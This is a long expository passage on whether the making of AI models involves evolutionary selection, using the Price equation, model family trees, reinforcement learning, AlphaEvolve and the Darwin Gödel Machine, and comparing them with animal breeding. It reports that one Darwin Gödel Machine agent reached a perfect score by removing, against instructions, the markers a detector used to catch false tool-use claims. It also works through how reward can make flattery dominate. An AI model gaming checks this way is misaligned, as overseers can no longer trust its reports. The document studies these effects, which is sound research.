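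Laufer and colleagues compared models mainly by their metadata, the short record that lists a model's licence, languages, task and other details. They treated this record like DNA and counted the terms that two records shared, giving more weight to rare terms. Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. This is evidence of the resemblance that Lewontin's conditions require, at least in the traits the metadata describe.

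They also found that siblings were, on average, more like each other than like their parent. Random changes should have the opposite effect, because two children that each differ from their parent by three random changes will usually differ from each other by about six. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same way, as when two people adapt the same multilingual model and both list only English.

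Particular traits also tended to change in one direction. About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, and these changes were usually away from restrictive commercial licences. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of these changes followed the order, whereas random changes would follow any order only about half the time. Children also tended to list fewer languages than their parents and to move towards English. Their documentation was about 5,000 characters shorter than their parents' and roughly half as long.

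Laufer and colleagues suggest that such trends reflect environmental pressures, like a large market for English-language products. They may be right, but the trends are differences between parents and children, so they belong in the transmission term and are not evidence that English-language models leave more descendants. The average change in documentation is already weighted as the equation requires, because every parent–child pair counts once, so a parent with ten children counts ten times.

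Calculating the selection term also requires knowing whether models with a particular trait have more children. The published averages allow a rough guess for documentation length. If parents' documents are twice as long as their children's and the difference is 5,000 characters, parents' documents average about 10,000 characters, compared with about 3,600 for all documented models on the site. Models that people adapt therefore seem to have much longer documentation than average, which would make the selection term positive while the transmission term is negative. This would resemble Nettle's singers, who admired complicated songs but passed on simpler ones.

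The guess is crude because it compares parents with every documented model on the site rather than with others of their own generation. It also doesn't show that longer documentation causes people to adapt a model. Large companies probably write longer documents, and people may adapt their models because the models are good. In Sober's terms, there would then be selection of long documentation but not selection for it.

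The transmission term also does not show how much of the drift was deliberate. About 30% of derived models have documents containing phrases such as "automatically generated", so software explains some of the change. Laufer and colleagues warn that changes to the website can also alter what people report. Most importantly, someone can change a model's metadata without changing the model. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), fine-tuning usually changes only a small fraction of the information in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The derived model keeps most of its parent's knowledge and the same way of dividing text into pieces. The rapid change that Laufer and colleagues found in the metadata may therefore coexist with much slower change in the models themselves.

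### How a new ability entered the family trees

In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used the same collection to follow a more substantial trait, the ability to work with both images and text. He compared the listed tasks of parents and their fine-tuned children. Only 50 of the 22,928 children of text-generating models (about 0.2%) were vision-language models, compared with 1,005 of the 1,526 children of vision-language models (about 66%).

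Vision-language models became common in the major open families in 2024 and 2025, but people rarely made them by ordinary fine-tuning of a text model. About 60% had no recorded parent, and Cebrian compares these to the founders of a new biological population. Their developers had to add a part that processes images and train the combined model on suitable data. Other people then adapted the founders, and the adapted models usually kept the ability to process images. One founder, Donut, accounted for 28% of the recorded cases in which one vision-language model was derived from another.

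Design seems to have introduced the ability, and copying seems to have spread it. But Cebrian's figures do not show how much selection contributed, because vision-language models could grow in number without leaving more children per model than text models do. The equation derived above also leaves out founders, because it assumes that every successor has a parent. If founders make up 60% of a generation, their traits may affect its average more than selection and transmission combined, and we would have to count their contribution separately.

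Some of these founders also have ancestors that nobody recorded. Cebrian notes that many vision-language models reuse an existing text model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it reuses another model's weights, but not if it only shares the other's code or architecture. This rule is sensible for tracing weights, but it misses other kinds of descent, since engineers can copy an idea without copying any weights.

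Training data can connect models too. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tests whether a preference can pass down a line of models through such data. The researchers fine-tuned a model to prefer owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any answer that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining numbers, and repeated the process with each new model. Only the first model in the line was trained on text about owls. A family tree based on weights would show all the models as children of the same base model, and would miss the line of descent that any preference had to follow.

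Even the recorded parents may be wrong, because they depend on what people choose to report. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) try to recover family trees from the models' outputs. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the text it trained on, and the model's descendants inherit this increase. If model B shows traces of A's training as well as its own, but A shows no trace of B's, then B probably descends from A. Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 family trees that they built from three base models and seven tasks, which are much less varied than the models on Hugging Face.

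### Models with several parents

The Price equation is easiest to use when every successor has one parent, but people can also merge models by combining their weights. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), which covers more than 2.5 million Hugging Face records, gives the example of Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, whose recorded predecessors include an image model from Google and a language model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

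Frank's 2012 paper handles such cases by assigning each parent a fraction of the successor. The choice of fractions can change the sign of the transmission term even when the models stay the same. Suppose a model that scores 0.7 on agreeableness has parents that score 0.8 and 0.2. If the parents get equal shares, their average is 0.5, and the term is positive because the successor scores 0.2 higher. If the first parent gets 90%, the weighted average is 0.74, and the term is negative because the successor scores 0.04 lower.

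For AI models, it is often unclear what the fractions should be. A new model may take its weights from one predecessor, some of its training data from another and its design from published work on a dozen more. Nettle raises the same difficulty for songs, and quotes Godfrey-Smith's view that something with too many parents has no parents at all. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, offers a version of the equation in which one thing can be another's parent to a greater or lesser degree. This makes the calculation possible, but someone still has to decide the degrees.

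### Cause, chance and missing records

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any population, whatever caused the change. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that the way to win is to score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner replies that this is useful information for a child who is just learning what the game is about. The reply is fair up to a point, because the equation defines selection clearly and shows that a trend alone is not evidence of it. But the equation cannot predict the next generation, and a covariance between agreeableness and success does not show that agreeableness caused the success, since the agreeable models might also have been the cheapest.

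Chance is a serious problem when there are few models. If a lawsuit unrelated to agreeableness had prevented the model that scored 0.8 from having successors, the selection term would have fallen from +0.15 to zero. Gardner describes a version of the equation that removes luck by using each model's expected number of successors. Biologists can estimate that number from many similar animals, but a company with four models has very little data for such an estimate.

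*Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies the equation to things that people make together, and distinguishes selection among versions from the changes people make when they rework them. A similar study of AI models would need a record of every version, and the companies that make the most widely used models do not publish one. Outsiders can see most of the models these companies release but not the candidates they reject, and often cannot tell which earlier model a new one came from.

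A company could calculate these shares itself if it gave every candidate the same test, recorded which models each one came from and noted what its engineers expected. To do this for the sycophancy in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI would first have to retest old versions, because none of its pre-launch tests had measured sycophancy.

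## Which steps in making an AI model involve selection?

Comparisons of released models miss any selection inside the lab. To find it, we must check each step in making a model against Lewontin's conditions: variation, differences in the number of successors, and resemblance between successors and predecessors. Gradient descent, the main training method, does not meet them. Reinforcement learning comes close, and some recent systems that search for better programs meet them fully.

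### Gradient descent

Gradient descent starts with one set of weights. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss on the training examples would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. If $x_i$ is one of the weights, $U$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the update rule is

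$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \alpha\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

The fraction is the slope of the loss for that weight. Suppose a model has a single weight, $x$, which starts at 0, and its loss is $(x-3)^2$. The slope at 0 is −6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves the weight to 1.08. Further steps move it closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

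The training program keeps only one set of weights at a time and never makes a rival version, so there is no population in which one version could leave more successors than another. Each set of weights resembles the one before it, but that meets only one of Lewontin's conditions. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for all the change. Training programs usually estimate the slope from a random batch of examples, which makes the path less regular but doesn't create competing versions.

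Some people still call gradient descent a kind of selection, and they can point to a mathematical result. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simple form of evolution:

1. Change every weight in a network by a small random amount.
2. Calculate the loss of the changed network.
3. Keep the change if the loss has not risen, and otherwise go back to the old weights.
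4. Repeat.

Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of the random change to each weight. Whitelam and colleagues proved that when $\sigma$ is very small, the weights on average follow

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{1}{|\nabla U|}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

where $|\nabla U|$ is the overall steepness of the loss. This is gradient descent with steps whose length does not depend on the steepness. If the procedure sometimes accepts a harmful change, with a probability that falls as the harm grows, the average path is that of ordinary gradient descent.

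Tests of the result used a network with 90 parameters that learned to reproduce a sine curve, and a deeper network with 7,489 parameters. Single runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, while the average of many runs stayed close to it. The match broke down when the random changes were too large.

The mutation procedure could reasonably count as selection on a tiny scale, because the old network and its mutant differ and only one of them produces the next mutant. The proof shows that these blind trials can reach the same weights as gradient descent, which follows a calculated slope, so the finished weights may not reveal which method produced them. It does not show that gradient descent itself makes such trials.

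The two methods also differ in how much movement they waste. In the network with 7,489 parameters, a typical random change moves the weights a total distance of about $87\sigma$, but the average progress down the slope is only about $0.4\sigma$ per trial, so nearly all the movement is sideways. Gradient descent moves straight down the slope because the program has calculated the downhill direction. This calculation is foresight, but only about how small changes affect the training loss.

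Biologists have also used ideas about learning to explain evolution. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) applies results about learning in networks to the evolution of organisms. It argues that evolution and learning are functionally equivalent in ways that help explain how a species could become better at evolving. If the equivalence holds, it supports calling evolution a kind of learning as much as it supports the reverse. Even so, gradient descent does not meet Lewontin's conditions, which concern how a process works, because it involves no differences in reproduction.

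### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks more like selection because the model produces many different answers. We can treat the possible answers to a prompt as a population, and each answer's probability as its share of that population. If an answer earns a high reward, its share rises.

The mathematics is simplest when the model chooses among a fixed set of answers. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, work it out for a model that chooses among fixed ways of behaving. Let $w_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ and $r_i$ its average reward. The model has an adjustable score $\eta_i$ for each answer, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

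$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

The average reward over all answers is $\bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j$. Policy gradient methods adjust the scores in the direction that raises this average. One version, the natural policy gradient, measures the size of an adjustment by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. Under this version, each score simply rises at a rate equal to the answer's reward:

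$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = r_i$$

To see what happens to the probabilities, take the logarithm of the formula for $w_i$ and differentiate it:

$$\frac{1}{w_i}\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \frac{d\eta_i}{dt} - \sum_j w_j\frac{d\eta_j}{dt} = r_i - \bar r$$

Multiplying both sides by $w_i$ gives

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe selection among types that always produce offspring of their own type. An answer becomes more common if its reward is above average and less common if it is below average, so reward takes the place of fitness.

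Suppose a user asks a model for its opinion of a poem. The model flatters the user with probability 0.1, for a reward of 0.6, and otherwise gives a plain assessment, for a reward of 0.5. The log-odds of flattery, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the plain reply, rise by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per unit of time. They start at about −2.2 and reach zero after about 22 units, when the two replies are equally likely. After 44 units the model flatters the user 90% of the time, although the reward for the plain reply is nearly as high.

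Real training proceeds in separate steps. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes each step: the program multiplies each probability by an exponential of its expected reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for two types of animal in a breeder's flock uses the same arithmetic. In the poem example, one step of size 1 gives flattery about 1.11 "offspring" for each one left by the plain reply, which raises flattery's share from 10% to about 10.9%. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) bases a learning method on the same correspondence.

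The ordinary policy gradient only resembles the replicator equation. Barzdukas and colleagues show that it changes each score at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The extra $w_i$ slows the spread of rare answers. In the poem example, flattery would take about 66 units of time to become equally common, instead of 22. If two answers share the highest reward, the replicator equation keeps the ratio between them constant, but under the ordinary gradient the initially more common one pulls further ahead.

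A real language model's answers all depend on the same weights, so rewarding one answer can change the probability of others, including answers the model has hardly ever given. The replicator equation is exact only in the simplified case where each possible answer has a separate score.

Whether answers reproduce is a harder question. A flattering answer becomes more common only because the training program adjusts the model's weights, and Godfrey-Smith distinguishes this kind of central mechanism from reproduction. Reinforcement learning meets Lewontin's conditions only if a rise in an answer's probability counts as leaving successors.

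Barzdukas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which training visibly selected among behaviours a model already had. They fine-tuned a small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, on answers from two invented characters. Alice correctly answered questions labelled A and refused to answer questions labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name.

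The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training on questions labelled B favoured Bob in the same way. The reward in the main experiment never depended on what the model did under label B, so training involved selection of Alice's refusals but not selection for them. The researchers put both characters into the model deliberately, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like this one. The result shows that reinforcement learning can work by selecting among existing behaviours, but it does not show how much of ordinary training works that way.

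### Choosing among versions and answers

Developers also choose directly between versions of a model. During training they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and may go back to an earlier one if later training has made the model worse. They also train versions with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that gradient descent does not adjust, and keep the version that scores best on their tests. This is artificial selection, because the versions differ and whatever developers build from the chosen one resembles it. But it often lasts for only one round, because the next project may begin with fresh weights, in which case small improvements cannot accumulate.

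Checkpoints from a single run are an unusual population because each one descends from the one before. A developer who goes back to an earlier checkpoint is choosing an ancestor over its descendants. Runs with different hyperparameters are more like siblings.

Lineages last longer in population-based training. A program trains many models at once, periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, and slightly changes the copies' hyperparameters. This procedure meets all of Lewontin's conditions, even though each model learns by gradient descent between replacements.

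Selection can also happen after training, when somebody uses the model. In best-of-several sampling, the model writes several answers to a question and a scoring program picks one to show the user. Suppose each answer has a 30% chance of being right, the answers are independent, and the scoring program always recognises a right answer. Four answers then give the user a 76% chance of seeing a right one. But the model has not improved, and its first attempt at the next question still has a 30% chance of being right. The chosen answer is not used to produce later ones, so this is sorting without copying. If developers later train the model on the chosen answers, those answers affect what it writes next, and the sorting becomes part of a longer process.

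### Distillation and merging

In distillation, developers train a new model, the student, on the output of an existing model, the teacher. The student comes to resemble the teacher even if the two started with different weights, so distillation is a form of inheritance, usually from one parent. It involves selection when developers pick the best of several models to be the teacher, or keep only some of the teacher's answers. A developer that distils its only model into one smaller model makes a successor without choosing between competitors.

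Merging gives a model two or more parents. The simplest method is to average the parents' weights. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of the same weight in two parents, and $\lambda$ is the share given to the first, the merged model has

$$x_i = \lambda a_i + (1-\lambda)\,b_i$$

Merging AI models by averaging their weights differs from genetic inheritance in animals. A lamb receives whole copies of genes from each parent, and a gene whose effect is hidden in one generation can pass unchanged to the next and show its effect there. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.8 in another, an equal merge gives 0.5, and merging such offspring with one another will never bring back 0.2 or 0.8. Repeated averaging therefore uses up the variation that selection needs, unless developers keep the original models or continue training the merged ones. Critics of Darwin raised the same problem in the nineteenth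 century, when many naturalists thought that parents' traits blended in their offspring.

As with distillation, whether merging involves selection depends on how developers use it. If they make twenty merges with different shares of the original models and keep the best, they are selecting among them.

### AlphaEvolve

Some researchers build selection into their systems on purpose. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, describe livestock breeding as artificial selection combined with natural reproduction, since a farmer chooses the parents but not how heredity works. In evolutionary computing, people decide how programs vary and reproduce as well as which ones succeed.

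In the simplest such systems, the variation is random. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind in which language models write the variants instead. It works as follows:

1. A person describes a problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a function that scores any solution.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
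3. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes a change to the parent.
4. The system makes the change, runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the cycle starts again.

The database balances high scores against variety so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. Selection can still be strict. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the database.

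AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method that also extends to larger matrices of complex numbers, published by Volker Strassen in 1969, takes 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on.

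The variation in AlphaEvolve is strongly directed, because its language model receives a description of the problem and generates variants intended to solve it. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, used smaller language models and needed millions of attempts, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The two systems also differ in other ways, but Novikov and colleagues found, in tests that changed one part of the system at a time, that AlphaEvolve does better with a better language model. Much of its success must therefore come from the source of the variants.

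Selection still contributes to the result. The evaluator rejects the language model's mistakes, and the improved program for finding matrix methods took 15 successive changes. For many of the mathematical problems, the system evolved search programs that each started from the best solution found so far. Early winners were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at making fine adjustments. The criteria for success therefore changed as the solutions improved, much as a change in prey can alter which wolves do best.

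People decide what the system selects for, and a program called the evaluator applies their standard. This is methodical selection, with people in the role of the breeder. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up study, describes a loop that "mimics natural selection", but adds that the user typically provides the evaluator. Writing a good evaluator can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For the matrix problem, the evaluator rounds each number to the nearest whole or half number, so that only exact methods count.

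### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and a program that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. The agents rewrite this program.

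The search begins with an archive of one agent. A fixed rule picks parents from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children, but any agent can be picked. The parent examines its own test records, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code to make a child. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems. The original agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes gave the agents finer editing tools. The search also produced a form of best-of-several sampling, in which an agent attempts a task several times and a language model chooses the best attempt.

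The gains carried over to another model and another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In one test, the original agent wrote every change, so improvements in later agents did not improve the editing. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In another test, they removed the archive and always changed the most recent working agent, so one bad change could hold back every later agent. This nearly removes selection by score, because almost every agent gets exactly one successor regardless of its score. But it also removes the variety in the archive, so the comparison cannot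 show how much selection and variety each contributed.

Keeping a variety of versions probably mattered. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and a breeder who kept only the top scorer would have discarded both.

The system also produced a clear case of gaming the score. Claude sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not, so the researchers ran a separate search for agents that would stop this. The original program added special markers to its record whenever the model used a tool, and the scoring program counted a false claim if those markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the score. Another got a perfect score after only two changes in its line of descent, because it had removed the markers, against instructions. The false claims continued, but the scoring program could no longer detect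 them.

A language model wrote the change that disabled the detector while trying to improve its result. Blind selection could have rewarded the same trick, but only after a random change happened to disable the detector. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more common when the code was not hidden. Directed variation can therefore make both good and unwanted solutions easier to find.

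AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both meet Lewontin's conditions because their programs differ, high scorers tend to leave more successors, and each successor keeps most of its parent's code. People designed both systems and chose the tests, which is why Boudry considers the Darwin Gödel Machine a case of breeding. But neither system evolves a language model's weights. Zhang and colleagues leave agents that retrain the model they run on for future work.

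Later systems alter parts of the process that the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves fixed. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Dairy farmers similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This gives the system more control over how variants arise, but not necessarily over what counts as success. The approach has also spread beyond Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

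| Step | Source of variation | Selector | Inheritance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | None, since there is one set of weights | None | Each update starts from the previous weights | Not selection |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers the model samples | Reward signals that developers choose | Rewarded answers become more likely | Selection if a rise in probability counts as reproduction |
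| Choice of checkpoint or hyperparameters | Stages of one run, or runs with different settings | Developers, using test scores | Later models may reuse the winner's weights or settings | Artificial selection, often for a single round |
| Best-of-several sampling | Answers the model samples | A scoring program | None, unless developers train on the winners | Sorting without reproduction |
| Distillation | Differences between teacher and student | None, unless developers choose among teachers or answers | Usually one parent, through its output | Inheritance, not selection by itself |
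| Merging | New combinations of weights | None, unless developers choose among parents or merges | Two or more parents, through their weights | Inheritance, not selection by itself |
| AlphaEvolve | Changes a language model writes | An evaluator that people supply | The child keeps most of its parent's code | Methodical selection of directed variants |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Changes agents make to their own code | Benchmark scores and a fixed rule for picking parents | The child keeps most of its parent's code | Methodical selection of directed variants |

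## What do breeders get that they did not choose?

The Darwin Gödel Machine selected for agents that made no false claims, but the agent with the perfect score had disabled the detector for such claims. Animal and plant breeders have long been getting results they did not choose. American dairy farmers selected cows for milk and got cows that were slower to conceive. Rice growers pulled up weeds for centuries and got weeds that look like rice. Geneticists can predict the dairy farmers' result with a short formula, but the weeds need a different explanation.

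### Traits that come along

The breeder's equation predicts how far a trait will move in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, $S$, is how far the chosen parents are above their population's average. The response, $R$, is how far their offspring are above that average. *Adaptation potential of the copepod Eurytemora affinis*, which applies the equation to a small crustacean, describes the heritability, $h^2$, as a measure of how much relatives resemble each other.

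Suppose a flock of sheep averages 4 kg of wool, and the shepherd breeds only from rams and ewes that average 5 kg. If the heritability is 0.36, their offspring will average 4.36 kg. The other 0.64 kg of the parents' advantage came from good grazing, luck and other things they could not pass on. In the Price equation, selection contributed +1 kg and transmission −0.64 kg.

Selection can also move a trait that the breeder ignores. One gene may affect two traits, and animals tend to inherit genes that lie close together on a chromosome as a block. Geneticists measure the resulting link between two traits as a genetic correlation, $r_g$, which runs from −1 to 1. The change in the ignored trait is a correlated response. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females*, a study of beef cattle, uses the standard formula:

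$$CR = i\,h_1\,h_2\,r_g\,\sigma_2$$

Here $i$ is the selection intensity, the selection differential measured in standard deviations of the selected trait. The terms $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the square roots of the heritabilities of the selected and ignored traits, respectively, and $\sigma_2$ is the standard deviation of the ignored trait.

Suppose breeders choose cattle for milk yield alone, with an intensity of 1.4, which is roughly what they get by breeding from the best fifth of the herd. Let $h_1$ be 0.6 for milk yield and $h_2$ be 0.2 for calving interval, the time between one calf and the next. The genetic correlation is 0.4, and calving intervals have a standard deviation of 20 days. Then

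$$CR = 1.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 \times 20 \approx 1.3 \text{ days}$$

The interval lengthens by about 1.3 days a generation, or 13 days in ten generations, though nobody selected it.

Genes account for only 4% of the variation in calving interval in this example, but this low heritability does little to protect the interval from selection for milk. If the breeders ignored milk and selected just as strongly for a shorter interval, the breeder's equation predicts that it would shorten by 1.4 × 0.04 × 20, or about 1.1 days a generation. Selection for milk would therefore lengthen the interval faster than direct selection could shorten it, because a cow's milk yield is a better guide to her genes than her calving interval is.

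### Milk and fertility in Holsteins

These invented values are close to real ones. Spencer, Hansen and colleagues, in *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle*, give heritabilities of 20 to 40% for milk yield and composition and about 4% for daughter pregnancy rate, the main American measure of cows' fertility. They also give a genetic correlation of about 0.35 between milk yield and "days open", the time from calving until the cow is pregnant again.

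The average American Holstein produced 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019). By 2004 a cow also took about 30 days longer to conceive. These trends alone don't show that selection for milk harmed fertility, because farmers could have changed how they fed, housed and bred their cows.

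The University of Minnesota had kept two lines of Holsteins under the same conditions since 1964. Breeders continually selected one line for high yield and did not select the other at all. The selected line followed the national trends, with more milk and lower fertility, while the unselected line stayed the same in both respects. A change in management therefore cannot explain the difference between the lines, though it may explain part of the national decline in fertility. Spencer and colleagues report that days open rose by 37 days from 1960 to 2000, and that researchers attributed about three quarters of the rise to genetics.

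Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of unselected and modern cows. They identified 234 regions that selection seemed to have changed, and more than half of these contained or lay near genes known to affect fertility. This is weak evidence on its own, because selection had affected roughly 40% of the genome and many genes are involved in reproduction. The better evidence is that DNA variants' effects on milk and on fertility were more strongly opposed in the regions with fertility genes than in the genome as a whole. The selected cows also had higher veterinary bills, and Ma and colleagues hypothesize that selection for milk weakened the cows' immunity as well.

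No farmer wanted less fertile cows. In Sober's terms, there was selection for high yield and selection of low fertility.

### How much did tameness change the foxes?

The evidence for the most famous example of a correlated response is weaker than the evidence from Holsteins. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox that farmers raised for fur. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut wanted to reproduce the early stages of domestication. Their team chose parents only by behaviour, breeding the foxes that showed the least fear and aggression towards people.

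The foxes became tame, and their bodies changed too. *Evolution of the sheep coat* gives the usual account, in which selection for tameness alone altered the skull, shrank the brain, lengthened the breeding season and produced white areas in the coat. Many biologists took this as support for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits shared by many domestic animals, such as floppy ears, patchy coats and shorter faces. If tameness is genetically linked to all these traits, people who selected only for calmness would have got the others without trying.

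Belyaev's first foxes came from fur farms, although accounts of the experiment sometimes describe them as wild. *Fear and Foxes* reports that their ancestors included foxes from Prince Edward Island in Canada, which had beautiful fur and could breed in captivity. Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued in 2020 that farmed foxes had already changed substantially before Belyaev began. Anyone who compares his tame foxes with wild ones therefore mistakes changes from decades of fur farming for effects of selection for tameness.

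*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* tests this argument by comparing the skulls of wild foxes, farmed foxes not selected for tameness, and foxes from the tame line. The skulls of the two farmed groups were more like each other than like the wild skulls, as Lord and colleagues would expect. However, along the main direction of variation, the unselected farmed foxes fell between the wild and the tame ones. Selection for tameness may have slightly extended a change in the skull that had already begun with farming. The samples were small, so neither result is firm.

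Evidence from other species also casts doubt on a general link between tameness and appearance. Most domesticated mammals have only some of the traits in the syndrome, according to *The taming of the neural crest*. If the same genes controlled pigmentation and stress response in dogs, dogs with less pigment in their coats should have a calmer stress response, but *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* reports that pigmentation did not predict levels of the stress hormone cortisol. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes another cause for the shared traits.

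Belyaev's experiment is still good evidence that selection on behaviour can make foxes tame quickly. This selection plausibly lowered their cortisol too, since a fox's stress response affects how fearful it is. The white patches are harder to interpret, because a rare coat colour can become common by chance in a population with few founders. Some of the other changes may have arisen earlier, when the foxes' ancestors were bred on fur farms.

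### Hens that share a cage

A breeder can also get an unwanted result because the selected animals affect one another. Suppose nine hens share a cage. An aggressive hen drives the others from their food, so she lays 10 more eggs a year and each of the other eight lays 5 fewer. A breeder who breeds from the best individual layers will select the aggressive hens. Once all nine hens are aggressive, each gains 10 eggs from her own aggression and loses 40 from the aggression of the others, so output falls by 30 eggs per hen.

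The breeder in this example wants a productive flock but judges hens by their individual output, which only approximates that goal. The simple breeder's equation does not account for this mismatch because it treats a hen's record as a product of her own genes and surroundings. Geneticists have extended the theory to include the effects of one animal's genes on the performance of others, which *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* calls associative effects.

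One solution is to select whole cages. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. He housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because the hens lived about twice as long, although they also laid more often. Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim the beaks of such hens, a practice meant to limit pecking injuries.

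Muir compared his hens with unselected hens kept in single cages. He did not compare them with a line selected hen by hen, so his results show that choosing whole cages worked very well, but not what choosing individuals would have done. The control hens also never lived in shared cages, so we cannot rule out that something besides selection helped the later generations, though it would have had to help a great deal.

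*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment that compared two ways of selecting Japanese quail for weight at six weeks while restricting the birds' food. In one line, researchers considered only each bird's genetic effect on its own weight. In the other, they also considered its effects on its cage-mates. After 23 rounds of selection, the line selected with cage-mates in mind had gained about 0.5 g per round. The other line had gained nothing, and its mortality had risen. The weight gain and the rise in mortality were each only about twice their margin of error, but a later experiment on the same population gave similar results. The birds selected only for their own weight seem to have inherited a greater capacity to grow but also to have done more harm to one another, and the two effects cancelled out.

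Organisms other than birds also compete over food or space. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports that the leaf area of thale cress responded when an experimenter selected whole groups of plants but not when he selected individuals.

### Weeds that pass for rice

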